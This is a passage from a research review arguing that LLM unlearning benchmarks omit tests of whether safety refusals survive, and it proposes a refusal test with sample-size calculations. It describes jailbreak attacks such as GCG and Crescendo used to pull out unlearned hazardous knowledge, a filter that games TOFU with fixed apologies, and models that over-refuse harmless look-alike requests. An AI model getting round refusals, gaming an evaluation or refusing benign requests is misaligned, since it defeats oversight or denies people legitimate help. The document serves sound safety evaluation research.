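| TOFU | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Phi-1.5 | Llama only | Answer probability and word overlap on forgotten authors | The same on retained authors, real authors and world facts | Written, plus probabilities | No |
| *MUSE* | Llama-2-7B, ICLM-7B | No | Copying of the text, answers about it, traces of training on it | Answers about retained text | Written, plus probabilities | No |
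| WMDP | Zephyr-7B-beta, Yi-34B-Chat | Little in Zephyr, some in Yi | Forced-choice accuracy | MMLU, MT-Bench | Written only in MT-Bench | No |
| RWKU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini | Yes | Questions about the celebrities, including adversarial ones | Related facts, reasoning, truthfulness and others | Mostly written | No |
| WMDP++ | Llama-3-8B, Zephyr-7B-beta | Little in Zephyr, uncertain for Llama | Forced-choice accuracy, with and without jailbreaks | MMLU, boundary questions | Multiple choice | No |

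None of the six benchmarks asks for help with a harmful task outside the forgotten subject. Some unlearning research uses harmful requests. One of the five popular test sets, PKU-SafeRLHF, comes from work on safety training, and MUBENCH measures refusals directly. But researchers use these tests to unlearn harmful behaviour, so a change in refusals is the intended result. The tests don't show what happens to refusals when a model forgets a novel or a virology paper.

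### Why the benchmarks leave refusals out

A refusal test would reveal very little about some of the starting models, because they rarely refused to begin with. Both *MUSE* models and Phi-1.5 are pretrained models without safety training, and Zephyr complied with most SoSBench requests even before unlearning. But this can't explain why Who's Harry Potter, TOFU and RWKU omit a refusal test, because they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which both refuse most openly harmful requests.

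TOFU first fine-tunes the model on 4,000 harmless answers. Benign fine-tuning like this can weaken refusals by itself, as Qi and colleagues found with the same Llama model. A researcher who compared an unlearned TOFU model with Meta's original release might therefore blame unlearning for damage caused by the initial fine-tuning. The right baseline is the model after that fine-tuning but before unlearning.

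Safety training is seldom included, and the reason that fits every row of the table is that the benchmarks define success by the forget and retain data alone. Unlearning usually has a broader aim, which is to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. That model would have gone through the same safety training, so it would refuse to write a phishing email. An unlearned model that agrees to write one does not meet that aim.

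Retraining a large model for comparison usually takes too much compute, so benchmark designers test the unlearned model on a sample of the behaviour they would expect from a retrained one. They ask about the forgotten material and about harmless material that the model should still know. A model that stopped refusing requests altogether would lose nothing on the harmless questions. In TOFU the full comparison is practical because it requires only a second round of fine-tuning on the retained authors. Researchers could give the unlearned and retrained models the same harmful requests with little extra work.

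Forced-choice scoring also hides refusals, since it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, also recorded the token that each model would write next. If that token wasn't one of the four letters, they gave the answer 25%, the score for guessing, so a refusal, an explanation and gibberish were all scored the same.

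Only 40% of the answers from an RMU copy of Zephyr were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Its overall score was therefore roughly

$$0.4\times 40\% + 0.6\times 25\% = 31\%.$$

Nearly half of that score came from replies that contained no usable answer. A model that refused every question would score 25%, which is also the ideal score for forgetting. This problem affects WMDP and WMDP++, but TOFU, MUSE and RWKU ask for written answers and could easily include requests that a model should refuse.

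Some of these tests use jailbreaks, but only to extract forgotten knowledge. In WMDP++, an attack succeeds when it makes the model choose the correct answer to a hazardous question. Such attacks can reveal a lot about forgetting. Diamant and colleagues tested two unlearned Llama-3-8B models, one trained with RMU and the other with a simplified form of NPO. On plain biology questions, the RMU model scored 25.0% and the NPO model scored 26.1%. Under the most successful jailbreak, the RMU model scored only 28.1%, while the NPO model scored 60.1%.

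The attacks included GCG and Crescendo, which other researchers use to overcome refusals. The same software could therefore test jailbreak resistance, with requests for phishing emails or malware in place of the hazardous biology questions. The scoring would also have to change, from whether the model picks the correct multiple-choice answer to whether it agrees to help.

Finally, many benchmarks count a refusal as successful forgetting. Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this on TOFU with a filter that searched each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. They counted every apology as a success, so the filter scored between 99.7% and 100% on the forget questions, even though it changed no weights and removed no knowledge. It also scored 100% on the retain questions.

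They built the filter to expose a weakness in the benchmark, and they point out that a retrained model wouldn't reply with a fixed apology. But scoring refusals as a sign of forgetting also draws researchers' attention to whether refusals will spread to harmless questions. A benchmark with no harmful requests on other subjects can't detect the opposite problem, a loss of refusals on those subjects.

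Researchers choose between unlearning methods based on benchmark results. When benchmarks omit safety training, a method that weakens refusals could become the standard choice because it scores slightly better on WMDP. Large companies usually run separate safety tests before releasing a model and might discover the damage in time, but those tests come long after researchers have chosen a method.

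### What critics of the benchmarks say

Critics have mostly asked whether the knowledge is really gone and whether harmless knowledge survives. Thaker and colleagues modified TOFU by putting two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model got the forgotten author wrong and the retained one right. A model unlearned with a form of preference optimization declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to decide which prompts to disrupt, often treated the whole prompt as forbidden, but in one example it answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author.

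Their change to WMDP was even smaller. In each MMLU question, they replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. If anything, this should have made the questions easier. The original Zephyr model's accuracy generally rose, but the RMU model's fell by 28%. RMU can therefore have side effects that barely show on the standard test but become severe when a single word from the forgotten subject appears, so a refusal test should include some requests that mention biology in passing, such as a phishing email addressed to a hospital laboratory.

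The boundary questions in WMDP++ show a similar problem. After RMU, Zephyr's MMLU score was 57.6%, only about a point below the original, but its score on harmless biology questions close to the unlearned subject fell from 98% to 47%. GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. Still, with 100 questions in each subject, a 51-point fall is far too large to be sampling error. This is good evidence that an average score can stay stable despite serious damage in one area, and that damage could include a loss of refusals.

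*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that the tests can also underestimate forgetting. When attacked with a version of GCG, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on hazardous biology questions if the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3%, close to guessing, if they checked the text the model wrote.

The paper also points out that an optimised prompt may supply the answers itself. The attack string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could encode around 1,500 bits. About 1,430 bits are enough to specify the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions. The string may not have contained the answers, but because it could have, a high score after an attack doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge.

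The paper recommends that tests match how people will use a model, but it applies this principle only to finding forgotten information in different formats. Applied broadly, the principle would also require refusal tests for any chat model, because some users will ask for harmful help.

Thaker and colleagues don't consider the loss of previously learned refusals either. They recommend separating unlearning from alignment and censorship, and defining it as removing the influence of particular training examples. This would make the goal clearer, but it might encourage researchers to treat refusals as outside their scope. The stricter definition gives them more reason to test refusals, because removing a novel's influence shouldn't undo safety training.

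In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that unlearning can conflict with a model's existing safety mechanisms and make them less reliable. They argue, among other things, that a model may need dangerous knowledge to recognise danger. For example, a model that no longer understands a security vulnerability may fail to notice and avoid a similar one in a new context.

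This differs from the damage to refusal openings or hidden states discussed earlier, because the model might still refuse requests it recognises as harmful but fail to recognise some of them. The effect would probably be strongest on requests close to the forgotten subject, where the model may also be less able to help. It is less plausible for phishing emails, because recognising fraud doesn't require knowledge of virology.

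Barez and colleagues argue for these warnings but don't measure refusals. Their list of what an unlearning evaluation should cover has five items: whether forgetting extends to other wordings, whether harmless abilities survive, how much computation the method needs, whether the forgetting resists attacks, and whether it resists retraining. The list doesn't include whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Even critics who expect unlearning to interfere with safety measures haven't turned that concern into a standard test.

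### A test that could detect lost refusals

An adequate test should start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Researchers should test it before and after unlearning with the same requests, chat template and system prompt. They should choose the unlearned copy by how well it forgets the target material and keeps its general ability, before they look at its refusals. Otherwise, they could try 20 settings and report the one that happened to preserve refusals best.

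The harmful requests should cover many subjects outside the forget set, including fraud, malware, violence and harassment. An average score isn't enough, because Mushtaq and colleagues found that some kinds of refusal can collapse while others hardly change. Requests near the forgotten subject should be scored separately, because a model that has forgotten biology may give a useless answer to a request about toxins. Such an answer should count as neither a preserved refusal nor successful harmful help.

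Each request should appear in plain form and in several jailbreaks. Fixed, hand-written jailbreaks allow a direct comparison because the original and unlearned models receive the same text. Automated attacks such as GCG should run separately on each model, with the same amount of computation. A string optimised against the original model might fail on the unlearned one simply because the weights have changed, which would make unlearning look protective.

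The concern about attack strings that contain answers matters less here because the model never lost its ability to write a phishing email. The test measures whether the attack makes it comply. A string could still steer the model towards harmful text it wouldn't otherwise write, which is another reason to keep the computation equal.

The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests both before and after unlearning, but its refusals of harmless look-alikes rise from 5% to 40%. Its safety training hasn't survived intact, because the model has become much more reluctant to answer requests that look sensitive. This reluctance may be compensating for a poorer ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

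Training a control model only on the retain set, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, would help explain any drop in refusals. If the original model refuses 98% of harmful requests, the control 96% and the unlearned model 90%, further training on the retain set would account for about 2 points of the drop and adding the forget loss for about 6. The split is approximate because the retain and forget losses can interact.

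This control works for GradDiff, whose retain loss is ordinary fine-tuning, but not for standard RMU, because training on RMU's retain loss alone would leave the model unchanged. A better control would keep the RMU procedure but replace the biology papers with text on a neutral subject, such as gardening. If the model trained to unlearn gardening lost as many refusals as the one trained to unlearn biology, the cause would be the procedure rather than the removal of biology.

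### Separating harmful answers from broken output

Evaluators should check that a model's replies are coherent before judging whether they are harmful, because classifiers can make large errors on broken output. Song and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a Phi model forget its refusals, then inspected the replies that their evaluation had marked as unsafe. Of these replies, 48.6% were broken when the forget set contained only refusals. The share was 81.1% when the refusals were blended with personal data, 93.4% with fake news and 95.1% with copyrighted text.

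These errors can change the conclusion of a study completely. If a classifier marks a share $s$ of all replies as unsafe and a share $b$ of those are broken, the share of coherent unsafe replies is

$$s(1-b).$$

Suppose $s$ is 40%. The corrected rate is 20.6% with $b=48.6\%$ but 2.0% with $b=95.1\%$. The first model would be dangerous, and the second would mostly be unusable. These forget sets contained refusals, so broken output may be more or less common after ordinary knowledge removal. The incoherent NPO and GradDiff copies in the LessWrong study suggest it can be common there too.

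The error can also go in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues counted meaningless replies as safe, and some of Mushtaq and colleagues' rules counted a reply that failed to address the request as a refusal. The same nonsensical reply could therefore lead one study to report a loss of safety and another to report an improvement.

A better scoring system would classify each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer, broken output, or some other harmless reply. The last group would include "I don't know" and answers that miss the point. Researchers should report the share of replies in each group so readers can see what replaced any lost refusals.

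Software can do some of the sorting, but it needs more than one check. Perplexity under the original model should catch random strings of words, since they are very improbable. It may miss long repetition, because a word becomes easy to predict once it has appeared 50 times in a row. Counting repeated phrases would catch that. People should then read a random sample of replies from each group without knowing which model wrote them. With 200 replies from one group, they could estimate its error rate to within about 7 percentage points.

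### How many requests the test needs

The number of requests depends on the smallest loss that the researchers want to detect. Let $p_1$ be the refusal rate before unlearning and $p_2$ the rate afterwards. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 98% to 95%,

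$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0475)}{0.03^2}\approx 586.$$

If the refusal rate fell from 98% to 95%, the model would fail to refuse 2.5 times as many harmful requests. A test with the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used would have only about a 56% chance of detecting this fall. Detecting a fall from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800 requests, while detecting a fall to 90% would take about 135.

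This calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent. Giving both models the same requests can make the test more efficient, provided that the researchers record how each individual reply changes. Let $a$ be the share of requests that only the original model refuses and $b$ the share that only the unlearned model refuses. The number needed is then about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[a+b-(a-b)^2\big]}{(a-b)^2}.$$

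If unlearning removes 3% of refusals and adds none, 254 requests are enough. If it removes 4% and adds 1%, the net loss is still 3 points, but the test needs 429. Researchers won't know these percentages in advance, so about 600 requests would be a sensible minimum. The requests should also be distinct, since ten rewordings of a request for bomb instructions provide much less information than ten different requests.

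Jailbreak tests usually need more attempts than refusal tests because an attack success rate of 20% varies more by chance than a refusal rate of 98%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 attempts per model without pairing. A study with 600 requests could reach this number by trying two jailbreaks on each, although two attempts at the same request aren't fully independent.

More requests can't correct for differences between training runs, such as those that Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds. Suppose refusal rates vary between unlearning runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even with perfect measurement of each copy, detecting an average fall of 3 points from the original model would take about

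$$\left(\frac{2.8\times 2}{3}\right)^2\approx 3.5$$

runs, so at least four. Comparing the unlearned copies with a retain-only control would take about seven runs of each, because the control varies between runs as well. With a single run, even 10,000 requests would give a precise refusal rate for one copy but leave the method's usual effect unknown.
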